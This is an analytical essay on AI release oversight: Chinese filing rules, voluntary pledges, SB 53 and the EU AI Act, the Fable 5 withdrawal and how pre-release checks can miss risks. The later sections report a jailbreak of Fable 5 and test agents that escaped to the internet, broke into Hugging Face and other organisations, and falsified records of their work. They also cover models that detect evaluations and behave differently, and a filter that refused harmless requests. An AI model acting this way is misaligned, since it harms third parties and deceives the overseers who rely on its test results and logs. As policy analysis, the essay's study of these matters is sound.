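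An official from China's industry ministry said in July 2026 that the country's open-source models had passed 10 billion downloads worldwide, according to Global Times' *Global downloads of China's open-source AI models exceed 10 billion* (2026). The figure makes it hard to argue that review has crippled the industry. But it may include many downloads by the same user or program, and it covers open-weight models, which filing affects least. It also excludes any consumer chatbot that never opened to the public.

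The CAC could settle much of the argument by publishing when each company finished its model, submitted the file, received each request for changes, won acceptance and opened the service. The records would have to include applications that were refused or withdrawn. Researchers could then compare when a company published a model's weights or launched it abroad with when it opened the same model to the Chinese public. Since the model and the chips behind it are the same, a consistent gap would suggest that filing or ordinary business reasons delayed the Chinese release, and companies could help researchers tell the two apart.

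Researchers could also use Beijing's faster procedure to test the effects of filing. They could compare companies there, before and after the guidance scheme began, with similar companies in provinces where filing times did not change, and record how many advanced chips each company had. If the Beijing companies released more products but their models improved no faster, filing would have delayed sales without doing much to hold back the technology.

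## What happens when a developer does not comply

A company that finds the wait too long could release its chatbot without a filing number, or before finishing the tests it promised to do. Chinese law sets penalties for skipping a filing. Breaking a voluntary promise has usually harmed only the company's reputation, but California and the European Union now enforce some promises by law, and New York will start in January 2027.

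### Penalties in the Chinese rules

Under Article 21 of the Cyberspace Administration of China's *Interim Measures for the Management of Generative Artificial Intelligence Services* (2023), officials penalise violations under existing laws where these apply, including those on cybersecurity, data security, personal information, and scientific and technological progress. If no existing law covers the violation, officials can warn the provider, criticise it publicly and order it to correct the fault by a deadline. They can suspend the service if the provider refuses or the circumstances are serious. The police can also act if a violation breaches public security rules or is a crime.

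The April 2023 draft would also have let officials end a service permanently and fine its provider 10,000 to 100,000 yuan (about $1,450 to $14,500 at the time), according to DigiChina's translation, *Measures for the Management of Generative Artificial Intelligence Services* (2023). The final text omits both penalties.

Removing the fine had a limited effect because other rules still allow fines. The 2022 rules on algorithm filing set the same fine for a company that fails to file and refuses to correct this. The laws named in Article 21 allow much larger fines. Grave violations of the Personal Information Protection Law can bring fines of up to 50 million yuan or 5% of the previous year's turnover. Since January 2026, the Cybersecurity Law has allowed fines of up to 10 million yuan in the most serious cases. These larger fines mainly punish harms such as data leaks and illegal content, so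 a company that had only skipped its filing would probably face the smaller penalties. For a company the size of Tencent, a suspension would cost far more than a fine of 100,000 yuan.

### Enforcement against unfiled services

The CAC does much of its enforcement through campaigns. In April 2025 it began one against the misuse of AI. The first stage targeted several violations, including companies offering products without filing or registration. In June the CAC reported that officials had dealt with more than 3,500 AI products, including apps, agents and mini-programs (small apps that run inside a larger one such as WeChat). That total also covered other illegal products, such as tools for making fake nude pictures, so it doesn't show how many unfiled chatbots officials found or how likely they are to find one.

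Penalties have often been mild. In 2024 a district cyberspace office in Chongqing warned the operator of an AI writing site that had produced illegal content, and suspended the site's writing function for 15 days. A company described in Mondaq's guide launched an app without registering it, and only had to complete the registration. Losing customers may be a stronger deterrent, because some app stores refuse new products without an algorithm filing number.

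### Foreign services and downloaded models

The CAC has less power over companies abroad, and it would struggle to collect a fine from a developer with no staff or assets in China. If a foreign service reaches mainland users without following the rules, Article 20 lets the CAC ask other agencies to take "technical measures", which usually means blocking it. OpenAI doesn't offer ChatGPT in China, and in July 2024 it cut off Chinese developers using its programming interface. Some people still reach foreign chatbots through software that disguises their location. Others use resellers, whom officials can punish if they operate in China.

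Downloaded open-weight models leave a wider gap. A company that hosts one for the mainland public has to file, but someone who runs one on a home computer isn't offering a public service, so the Interim Measures don't require anyone to assess or filter it. Chinese criminal law still applies to what that person does with the answers. As home computers can run stronger models, a filing system for public services will cover less of what people can do with AI.

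### The record of voluntary promises

Companies have kept their voluntary promises unevenly. In July 2023 the White House announced commitments from seven companies, and nine more joined later. In 2025 Jennifer Wang and colleagues scored all 16 on those commitments. OpenAI scored highest, at 83%, but the average was a little over half. On protecting model weights from theft, the average was 17%, and 11 companies scored zero. The researchers could score only what the companies had made public, so a low score may reflect secrecy more than neglect, especially on security.

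In Seoul in May 2024, 16 companies promised to publish safety frameworks before a summit in Paris the following February, and four more signed later. METR counted 12 companies with published frameworks by the end of 2025. Some were late. xAI, for example, had only a draft at the time of the summit and finished it in August 2025.

Developers have also released models before publishing the reports that should accompany them. Google released Gemini 2.5 Pro in March 2025 and published its model card, a short version of a system card, about three weeks later. Google had called the first release experimental. In August, 60 British parliamentarians accused Google of breaking its Seoul commitments. OpenAI released GPT-4.1 in April 2025 without a system card, saying the model was not a frontier model. xAI released Grok 4 in July 2025 and published a model card the next month. Google and OpenAI could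 each defend themselves by interpreting a word in their own promises, and no outside body had authority to overrule them.

Developers did little better in later assessments. In December 2025 the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns for stricter rules, gave no developer a grade above C+ in its safety index.

In its 2023 Responsible Scaling Policy, Anthropic pledged to pause training if its models became more dangerous than its safeguards could handle. It removed that pledge in version 3.0, which took effect on 24 February 2026. Under the new policy, Anthropic would consider a delay if it had a significant lead over its competitors and thought the risk of catastrophe was serious, but it no longer promises to stop while rivals continue.

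Anthropic argued that if a careful developer paused alone, less careful ones would set the pace of development and the world might become less safe. It also said that tests often could not show clearly whether a model had crossed a threshold, and that governments had acted more slowly than it had hoped. Jared Kaplan, the company's chief science officer, told Time magazine that unilateral commitments no longer made sense while competitors were advancing rapidly. The company promised instead to publish safety roadmaps and regular risk reports.

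The argument about rivals is reasonable, and it is also the main argument for compulsory rules. But it already applied in 2023, when Anthropic made the pledge. Anthropic withdrew the pledge openly and broke no law by doing so. A voluntary pledge therefore gives the public little protection once keeping it would mean falling behind rivals.

### The accord's first deadlines

The White House accord of September 2026 set no deadlines when the six companies signed it. On 3 December, the companies and the administration's AI task force agreed on deadlines, according to a White House statement reported by CNA (2026). By 31 December 2026, each company is to form an internal team, hire an external auditor and announce how it will keep models from getting into computer systems in unexpected ways. By 31 January 2027, each is to have minimum standards for its internal controls. The companies also "will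 aim" to have an independent board committee meet by then to review compliance.

A company that misses these dates faces no penalty. Semafor, quoted in Political Wire's *Trump AI Task Force Sets First Safety Control Deadlines* (2026), calls the accord "nonbinding". Outsiders could easily tell whether a company had hired an auditor on time, but they would have more trouble judging whether its minimum standards were adequate, since each company can apparently write its own.

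### Laws that enforce a developer's own promises

California's SB 53, the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, makes some of these promises enforceable without requiring approval before release. *Trust but Verify* (Ziosi et al., 2026) explains the reasoning behind the law. Lawmakers risk locking in bad rules if they act too early and leaving the public exposed if they wait. California therefore lets companies design their own safety practices but requires them to disclose evidence, which officials can check and use to write later rules.

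The law applies to models trained with more than 10²⁶ computing operations, and its strictest duties fall on developers with over $500 million in yearly revenue. These developers must publish a safety framework, follow it, and report on each new frontier model by the time they release it. They must report a critical safety incident to the state within 15 days, or within 24 hours if people are in imminent danger. The attorney general can sue a developer that breaks its own framework, even if no other law requires what the developer promised.

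New York's RAISE Act is similar but gives developers only 72 hours to report an incident. Ziosi and colleagues note that SB 53 also inspired a framework in Illinois, SB 315. The EU AI Act goes further. Developers of the most capable general-purpose models must assess and reduce serious risks. Those that sign the accompanying code of practice also write a safety framework and give the European Commission a report on each model by its launch. They can launch without waiting for a reply, but the Commission can later test a model, restrict it or order its withdrawal.

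| Law | When it applies | Maximum fine |
|---|---|---|
| California's SB 53 | Since 1 January 2026 | $1 million per violation |
| New York's RAISE Act | From 1 January 2027 | $1 million for a first violation, $3 million for later ones |
| EU AI Act, general-purpose models | Duties since 2 August 2025; fines since 2 August 2026 | 3% of worldwide yearly turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher |

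For a developer that earns $20 billion a year, the largest fine for one violation in California would equal about 26 minutes of revenue, while a European fine could reach $600 million. The American fines would hurt mainly through publicity and repeated violations.

These laws also depend on what the company has promised, which gives it a reason to promise less or write vaguely. In February 2026 the Midas Project, a watchdog group, accused OpenAI of violating SB 53 by releasing GPT-5.3-Codex without safeguards that the company's framework required for a model rated High in cybersecurity. OpenAI replied that the wording was ambiguous and that the safeguards applied only to models that could also act on their own for long periods. A developer can also change its framework, as long as it publishes the new version and its reasons within 30 days. Anthropic could therefore drop its pledge to pause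 without breaking SB 53.

### How Fable 5 left the market

In June 2026 the US government had a chatbot withdrawn worldwide without using any of these laws. Anthropic had released the chatbot, Fable 5, to the public on 9 June. It used the same underlying model as Mythos 5, which Anthropic gave to a small group of partners for defending computer systems, but it had much stronger safeguards against helping with cyberattacks. US government testers, UK AISI and private firms had tried to defeat these safeguards before the launch. A person close to Anthropic said the government had approved the release, according to Reuters' *US saw risk of Anthropic models being diverted to foreign military intelligence* (2026).

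Researchers at Amazon, which invests in Anthropic and supplies it with computing power, then found a way round the safeguards. According to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), they prompted Fable to identify several software flaws and, in one case, to write code showing how to exploit a flaw.

The two sides disagree about how dangerous this was. David Sacks, the former White House AI adviser, described a jailbreak that could make a cyber weapon work. He said officials had asked Anthropic to fix or withdraw Fable, and that the company had refused. Anthropic said the flaws were minor and that other public models could find them too. It later reported that every model it tested, including its small Haiku 4.5, could write the same demonstration code. Rozenshtein (2026) sets out both accounts in *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI* and concludes that the facts remain unclear.

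Some observers give a different cause. The Council on Foreign Relations' *Myths, Fables, and Hard Truths About AI Governance* mentions a claim that Anthropic had shared a powerful version of the model with a South Korean telecommunications company without White House permission.

On 12 June, Anthropic received a letter from Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick requiring it to get a licence before giving any foreign national access to Fable 5 or Mythos 5, anywhere in the world. This applied even to foreigners living in the United States and Anthropic's own foreign employees. Bloomberg News, which saw a copy, reported in *Lutnick's letter to Anthropic warned of curbs on top AI models* (2026) that Lutnick threatened criminal and civil penalties if the company disobeyed. He cited the risk that military intelligence services in countries such as China and Russia might use the models, but gave no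 details of the jailbreak.

Lutnick's order did not cover American users, but Anthropic could not reliably check its users' nationality at short notice, so it switched both models off for everyone. In its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), Anthropic objected to recalling a product used by hundreds of millions of people over one narrow jailbreak. It argued that applying the same standard to every developer would stop nearly all new releases. More than 80 cybersecurity executives and experts signed an open letter asking the government to lift the restrictions.

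### How it came back, and what Anthropic promised

Lutnick eased the order in stages. On 26 June he let a list of approved American organisations use Mythos 5 again, along with their foreign employees and Anthropic's. The list included over 100 companies and federal agencies, according to Bove (2026) in *Anthropic's AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff*. Lutnick reserved the right to change it "at any time", according to Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026), and kept the restrictions on Fable. He withdrew the controls on both models on 30 June, and Fable returned on 1 July, nineteen days after Anthropic switched it off.

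Fable returned with a new filter that Anthropic said blocked Amazon's technique more than 99% of the time. Anthropic also said that CAISI's researchers had tested both the old and new safeguards and found them extremely strong. But the new filter also stopped more harmless coding requests, which Anthropic redirected to the weaker Opus 4.8. *Fable's Return and Fallout* reports complaints that the model also refused basic questions about biology. The order closed a serious gap if Sacks is right about the danger, but it made Fable less useful for little gain in public safety if, as Anthropic argues, weaker models could do the same work for an attacker. Nobody outside the dispute has published enough evidence to settle the question.

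When Anthropic announced Fable's return, it made four commitments to the government:

- It would give officials earlier access to models that significantly advance abilities relevant to national security, and to the models' safeguards, so that they could test both before a broad release. Anthropic's engineers would help.
- It would quickly tell officials about serious jailbreaks and misuse, let them test the safeguards it built in response, and show them its threat reports before publication.
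- It would set up teams for joint research and give the government computing power for its tests.
- It would work with the government and other developers on a shared, voluntary standard for security and testing.

Anthropic described these commitments as partly an extension of work it was already doing, and none of them requires it to wait for official approval. But the company made them while it was recovering from an order that Lutnick could have reimposed, so they are poor evidence of what it would have offered freely.

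Anthropic also began working with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and other partners to draft a scale for the severity of jailbreaks. It would measure how much more a jailbreak lets an attacker do than existing tools, how many kinds of attack it helps with, how much skill it takes to use and how easy it is to find. An agreed scale might have shortened the argument in June, since the two sides mainly disagreed about the first of these.

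### Whether the order was lawful

Greenberg Traurig's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* (2026) calls the order the first known use of export controls to restrict a particular frontier model. The Commerce Department relied on two powers. One, from a 2018 law, allows temporary controls on emerging technologies essential to national security. The other lets the department require a licence, by letter to a company, because the company's product might reach a foreign military intelligence service.

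The main legal doubt is whether using a chatbot counts as an export. Giving controlled technology to a foreigner inside the United States can count as exporting it to that person's country. But a chatbot's user receives only answers, while the weights stay on the developer's computers. Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) cites three advisory opinions, from 2009, 2011 and 2014, in which the Commerce Department treated remote access to cloud software as outside the export rules. The House of Representatives passed a bill in January 2026 to bring remote access under export controls, which suggests that its members thought existing law didn't cover it.

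Rozenshtein nevertheless considers the legal basis plausible. Export rules cover information needed to develop or use controlled items, and a model's answers might qualify if they helped someone build tools for cyberattacks. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* replies that Lutnick restricted the models themselves and did not identify any such answers.

The department could also point to distillation, in which someone sends a model huge numbers of questions and trains a copy on the replies. Access to the model would then give part of the technology to a rival. The Harvard essay also doubts this argument. The rules on releasing technology to foreigners inside the country exclude object code, the form of a program that a computer runs, even though a skilled engineer can partly reconstruct the original program from it.

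Legion LegalTech, a customer of Anthropic with employees in Canada, sued on 23 June and asked a judge to cancel the order. Spencer Fane's *Diana Lyn Curtis Shutzer Comments on AI Export Controls in Law360* reports that the company dropped the case once access returned. No court ruled on the department's legal theory, so the department can try it again on another model.

### Is American review voluntary in practice?

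Ten days before the letter, President Trump had signed the executive order, which states that it does not create mandatory licensing for new models. Critics from different political camps thought the Fable order contradicted it. The progressive Center for American Progress's *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* (2026) argues that the testing programme is now voluntary only in name. Transformer's *Washington made a frontier AI model disappear* concludes that releasing a frontier model now requires the government's permission. The Foundation for American Innovation's *What Should Be Done* (2026) also describes a licensing regime and criticises the administration for apparently not knowing what a company must do to pass.

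Lutnick's own words support them. When he lifted the controls, he wrote that officials had worked with Anthropic to "analyze and approve Fable 5", according to Fox Business' *Trump administration lifts Claude Mythos 5, Fable 5 export restrictions* (2026). So does OpenAI's restricted launch of GPT-5.6. On 26 June, while Fable was still unavailable, OpenAI limited access to the model at the government's request. Sam Altman called this "bad news" because the company had planned an open launch. The Center for American Progress cites an Axios report of 8 July that the administration had given OpenAI the "green light" for a broad release. OpenAI might have agreed to the limits anyway, but it had just seen what happened to a competitor that refused a request.

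The case for calling the system voluntary is weaker, but it has some support. No rule required officials to approve Fable before its release, and the public used it for three days before the government acted. The order applied to one company, and Rozenshtein cites reports that officials had no plans to restrict other models with similar abilities. In its published account of GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI says its own management decided to launch the model in September. According to Just Security, the executive order's disclaimer did rule out an approval system like the one for medicines, although the government's new cyber benchmark contains the beginnings of a workable mandatory system.

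The selective use of the order shows that officials weren't licensing every model, but it also raises the question of why they chose Anthropic. In February the Defense Department had labelled the company a "supply-chain risk" after it refused to let the military use its models for domestic surveillance or fully autonomous weapons. Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth celebrated the export order as proof that the Pentagon had been right to cut ties. Neither fact proves that the order was a punishment, since the jailbreak gave officials a separate reason to act. But the libertarian Cato Institute (2026) warns that the risk of retaliation is especially high for products that can create speech.

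Testing by the US government is still voluntary in law, but a large developer can't safely assume that it is free to refuse a request to hold back a model. In June the government used its power after release, so it worked more like a product recall than a licence. This was also harder to plan for than China's filing procedure. A Chinese company knows that it needs a filing number and roughly what to submit, whereas Anthropic had let officials test Fable in advance and still didn't know what would prompt a letter from the government.

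A developer could test the executive order's promise by declining a government request and launching its model to see whether it faced consequences. Anthropic has come closest to doing this when it refused officials' request to withdraw Fable, but the Commerce Department's order took the model off the market anyway. Anthropic had cooperated with the testing, so its case doesn't show what would happen to a company that refused to be tested at all.

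## What a check at public release leaves out

Most of the checks described so far take place shortly before a company offers a model to outsiders. A Chinese provider needs its filing number before it opens a chatbot to the public, and the American tests that officials finalised in August measure hacking ability before a model reaches "the wider world", in Stanciuc's words. *Frontier Safety Policies for AI Emergency Preparedness in China* (Zhang, Kodama and colleagues, 2026) describes a broader pledge, signed by 17 Chinese companies in December 2024, to assess models before making them public and to keep testing them afterwards.

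Release is a sensible time for a check because it can take a model from a few hundred users to millions, officials can easily tell when it happens, and a company that wants to start selling has a reason to cooperate. But a check at release comes too late to prevent harm during testing. In the summer of 2026, two leading American developers disclosed that models had broken into other organisations' systems during testing. At least one of those models was never meant for release, so a release check would not have covered it.

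### The break-in at Hugging Face

In July 2026 OpenAI was running ExploitGym, a test in which a model must exploit flaws in software to retrieve a hidden code. OpenAI described this as routine testing in its August technical report. The company had disabled some safeguards to measure the models' full ability.

Most of the harmful activity came from a research model that only a small number of employees used and that OpenAI did not intend to release. Agents running GPT-5.6 Sol, without its product safeguards, also took part. The agents were supposed to work separately and offline. The technical report gives these dates:

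- 12 May: During a training run, an agent leaves a note asking other agents for a missing file.
- 26 May: Agents reach the internet without permission. An OpenAI team notices some of this activity at about the same time.
- 27 June: A monitoring tool raises an alert. Staff trace it to the hacking test but advise that the test can continue.
- 5 July: OpenAI discovers that agents have taken control of an internal software service, and takes the service offline. Hacking tests resume two days later.
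- 8 July: Agents reach the internet again.
- 11 to 13 July: Agents break into Hugging Face's systems and take some private data.
- 19 July: An alert about OpenAI's own network starts the investigation that leads to Hugging Face. OpenAI discloses its role two days later.

A review tied to public release would not have covered the research model. Sol did have an informal review, and the administration had reportedly cleared GPT-5.6 for a broad launch by 8 July, the day the agents got back onto the internet.

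Defenders of release checks can reply that the public product was much safer than the version under test. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) reports that ChatGPT's standard instructions and surrounding software can make a model over 100 times less likely to compromise infrastructure during ExploitGym. Officials could therefore have been right to clear the product, but the models that attacked Hugging Face were running without those protections.

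Three researchers from METR and Redwood Research, another AI safety organisation, spent six days at OpenAI examining the agents' behaviour. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) estimates that about 1,200 agents used an unauthorised message board and that 700 of them joined the attack. The agents seemed to be trying mainly to find out how the test was scored. Some joined even though they recognised that the attack was outside their task.

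METR took no payment, though it accepted about $400,000 in computing credits. OpenAI could redact non-public information. The researchers relied heavily on AI agents to read the records, though METR says these agents are often unreliable. The researchers did not examine the earlier incidents in training, so the evidence that the trouble began in May comes only from OpenAI. The company had little reason to invent this evidence, since the earlier dates make its response look worse.

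The test was also partly at fault. According to OpenAI, 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on the message board were among 198 that none of its models had ever solved. METR found that some tasks were impossible by mistake.

### Anthropic's three incidents

OpenAI's disclosure prompted Anthropic to search its own records. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) reports that its models broke into three organisations during six of 141,006 test runs. The earliest incident was in April. Anthropic started looking in July and found all three within two days. By the time of publication it had reached two of the organisations, and neither had noticed the intrusions.

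The models were Opus 4.7, Mythos 5 and an internal research model. Anthropic had told them they were in a simulation without access to the internet, but a misunderstanding with Irregular, the outside firm that supplied the test environment, had left them connected to it. Opus 4.7 kept attacking after it recognised the systems were real. The research model broke into a company's application before it reached the same conclusion and stopped. Mythos 5 published a malicious software package that ran on 15 real systems.

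Anthropic considers its incidents closer to an operational failure than OpenAI's, because its models used an open connection and did not break out. That difference matters less for the timing of a review, because at both companies the harm occurred during tests meant to inform decisions about safeguards, with the usual safeguards off. A law that requires more testing before release will lead to more such tests, so companies and their contractors need security rules as much as government testers do.

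The danger extends to internal deployment, the use of a model inside the company that built it. Employees may use an unreleased model for months, and its agents may have access to valuable code and servers. Between 13 and 19 July, OpenAI's agents also attacked the company's own network and gained full control of a research cluster. China's Interim Measures exempt internal deployment, and Executive Order 14409 does not require developers to report it.

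### Changes after release

After a chatbot passes a review, its developer may change it in important ways by retraining it or giving it new tools. Attackers also keep looking for ways around its safeguards. Amazon's researchers got past Fable 5's safeguards within days of its launch, although government and private testers had already tried to.

A customer can also increase the risk without altering the model, for example by connecting it to payment systems or patient records. OpenAI's hundredfold difference matters here because a business that builds its own agent on the same model does not automatically get ChatGPT's instructions and controls, so a good test result for ChatGPT is weak evidence of how that agent will behave.

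In China, retraining a filed model can require a new filing, but practice guides disagree about how much retraining triggers one. Under the 2024 technical document on chatbot safety, providers were to repeat their own assessment after an important update, but the document did not define "important update". Companion services have a clearer rule, under which growth in user numbers can trigger a new assessment.

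American developers mostly decide for themselves when to test again. The April 2025 version of OpenAI's Preparedness Framework called for a new assessment if an update brought an unexpectedly large gain in ability, or if a change such as letting customers retrain the model made the old assessment outdated. Anthropic's October 2024 policy was more precise, requiring a full assessment after a fourfold increase in effective computing, a measure that also counts gains in training efficiency, or after six months of accumulated improvements. California requires developers to publish a new report when they release a substantially modified frontier model.

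The European code of practice may offer the best model for repeat testing. Zhang and colleagues explain that it provides for lighter evaluations at "trigger points", which a developer can base on the computing power used in training, the stage of development or the number of people with access. A developer would have to test again when the risk had probably changed, even if the product's name stayed the same.

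### Why nobody can recall open weights

Anthropic could switch Fable 5 off for everyone because it ran on computers that Anthropic controlled. The developer of an open-weight model cannot do this, because the weights are ordinary files and a downloaded copy works without contacting the developer. If testers later discover a serious danger, the developer can delete its own copy and warn users, but it cannot find or repair the other copies.

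In February 2023, Meta gave the weights of its first LLaMA model to approved researchers, and about a week later someone posted them on a file-sharing network. Meta asked websites to remove the copies, but the copies continued to circulate. A leak or theft can therefore have the same effect as a release, but with no launch date before which officials could require a review.

Users can also remove a downloaded model's safety training. In 2023 Simon Lermen and colleagues removed nearly all the refusals from Meta's largest Llama 2 chat model with one graphics chip and less than $200. A reviewer of open weights should therefore test what a model can do after someone has retrained it for harm. OpenAI did this before releasing its gpt-oss models in August 2025. It trained a version to perform as well as possible in biology and hacking, and concluded that even this version did not reach the company's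 threshold for High capability.

Such a test makes a mistake less likely but doesn't make it reversible. People may later find better ways to train the model or combine it with new tools, so a model that was safe to publish in 2025 might be more dangerous by 2027. This is a good reason to demand stronger evidence before releasing capable open weights than before launching a hosted chatbot. But it doesn't justify banning all open-weight models, since many are far too weak to cause a catastrophe.

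### Models that recognise a test

A model that can tell a test from ordinary use may behave differently in each. Training on test-like exercises, where caution earns high scores, can teach a model to be cautious in tests even if it has no plan to deceive anyone.

In *Large Language Models Often Know When They Are Being Evaluated* (2025), Joe Needham and colleagues measured how well AI models can tell tests from real use. They used 1,000 prompts and transcripts, some from tests and some from real use. Given one of each, the best model they tested, Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro, would rate the one from a test as more likely to be a test about 83% of the time. Guessing would give 50%, and the human comparison group reached 92%. Newer models may do better, and OpenAI and UK AISI both reported signs of this ability in GPT-6 Astra.

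If a model gives bad answers to a share *p* of questions in ordinary use, recognises a share *r* of test questions, and always behaves well when it recognises one, testers will see a failure rate of *p*(1 − *r*). For example, a chatbot that gives unacceptable answers to 30% of sensitive questions in ordinary use and recognises 80% of test questions would appear to fail only 6% of the time. It would pass the Chinese standard, which allows 10%. Asking more questions would make the 6% estimate more precise but no closer to 30%.

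In METR's more recent investigation, agents knew they were being tested and wrongly expected the scorer to check how they had found their answers, so they looked for ways to falsify the records of their own work. About 7% of the transcripts METR evaluated contained successful falsifications, all of them small. A reviewer who receives only a company's logs may therefore be reading a record that the model has altered.

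Models can also make the opposite mistake and take real systems for a simulation. Mythos 5 wrote in its reasoning that publishing its package on the real internet would be wrong, but then concluded that it was in a simulation, partly because the systems around it gave the year as 2026. More realistic tests could reduce the first mistake but make this one more common, because a model that often meets realistic tests has more reason to think a real system is simulated.

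This weakness affects a CAC filing number as much as an OpenAI system card. Both would be more reliable if reviewers compared test results with behaviour in actual use, which developers can observe and officials usually cannot. A certificate could also state which version and safeguards the testers examined and expire after a fixed period.

### Checks before and after release

The SAFE AI Act draft would require testing before internal deployment as well as public release. Another federal proposal, the Great American AI Act draft of June 2026, relies more on the developer. According to Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal*, it would require large developers to publish a framework that covers their decisions about internal use and to review that framework at least once a year.

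Anthropic's draft bill would limit the government's power over internal work. CNA's *Anthropic quietly pitches its own AI safety Bill to US lawmakers* reports that the draft would let only the Commerce Department suspend development, deployment or internal use, and only with a court order. Baker Botts' *Anthropic Proposes Its Own AI Safety Bill* (2026) notes that no incident disclosed by then had caused $1 billion in damage or widespread deaths. So the events at Hugging Face would probably not have justified a suspension unless officials could show that something much worse was imminent.

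Zhang and colleagues want China to start checking AI systems earlier too. They recommend that regulators require tests for catastrophic risks and make frontier developers maintain safety frameworks that apply throughout research and development.

Continuous monitoring could catch problems between formal reviews. OpenAI now requires it whenever models at least as capable as Sol use tools in training or evaluation. The company says its current system would have alerted staff more than a day before the agents entered Hugging Face. That claim deserves some caution because OpenAI improved the monitors after studying the incident. Alerts also help only if staff act on them, and in June staff let the test continue.

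Through incident reporting, the government would learn about failures that a company discovers itself. The European code gives companies two days to report serious disruption of critical infrastructure and five to report serious cybersecurity breaches, according to Zhang and colleagues. Under the draft Great American AI Act, developers would report critical safety incidents to the director of CAISI, according to DLA Piper's *US Federal*. The draft's definition of these incidents does not require actual harm, which is an advantage, since the warning signs at OpenAI in May had apparently hurt nobody. But unlike state laws, it leaves out cases in which a model deceives its developer to escape controls.

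METR also wants independent researchers to investigate the causes of serious incidents. According to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations*, the researchers would ask whether particular training runs had encouraged the behaviour and whether the developer's planned remedies would work. A full investigation could take weeks or months, so METR suggests that a narrower one could establish the basic facts sooner.

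The main objection to these remedies is that they reach far into private research. Under a bill that Senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal unveiled in 2025, developers would have to hand over code, training data and model weights on request, according to Biometric Update's *Bill before Congress would push federal oversight into frontier AI*. A government store of such material would attract spies, and officials could learn a company's plans long before it had a product. Prior approval would also be hard to apply to experiments, because they can involve tens of thousands of agents, as OpenAI's July tests did, and because a developer has to run a model before anyone can know how dangerous it is.

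Governments already supervise some private research when an accident could harm outsiders. American laboratories that hold anthrax, for example, must register with the federal government even if they never sell anything. AI is harder to regulate this way because a model's abilities may become clear only during training, so officials may not be able to list dangerous models in advance as they do dangerous microbes.

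A narrower law could regulate how an experiment is run and let the company choose what to study. If a model's hacking ability exceeded a set level, its developer would need a tested barrier between the model and the internet, live monitoring, and a named person with authority to stop the run. Inspectors could check all three without approving the research or copying the model's weights. Such a law would probably have made the July break-in less likely, if OpenAI had recognised the research model's hacking ability early enough.
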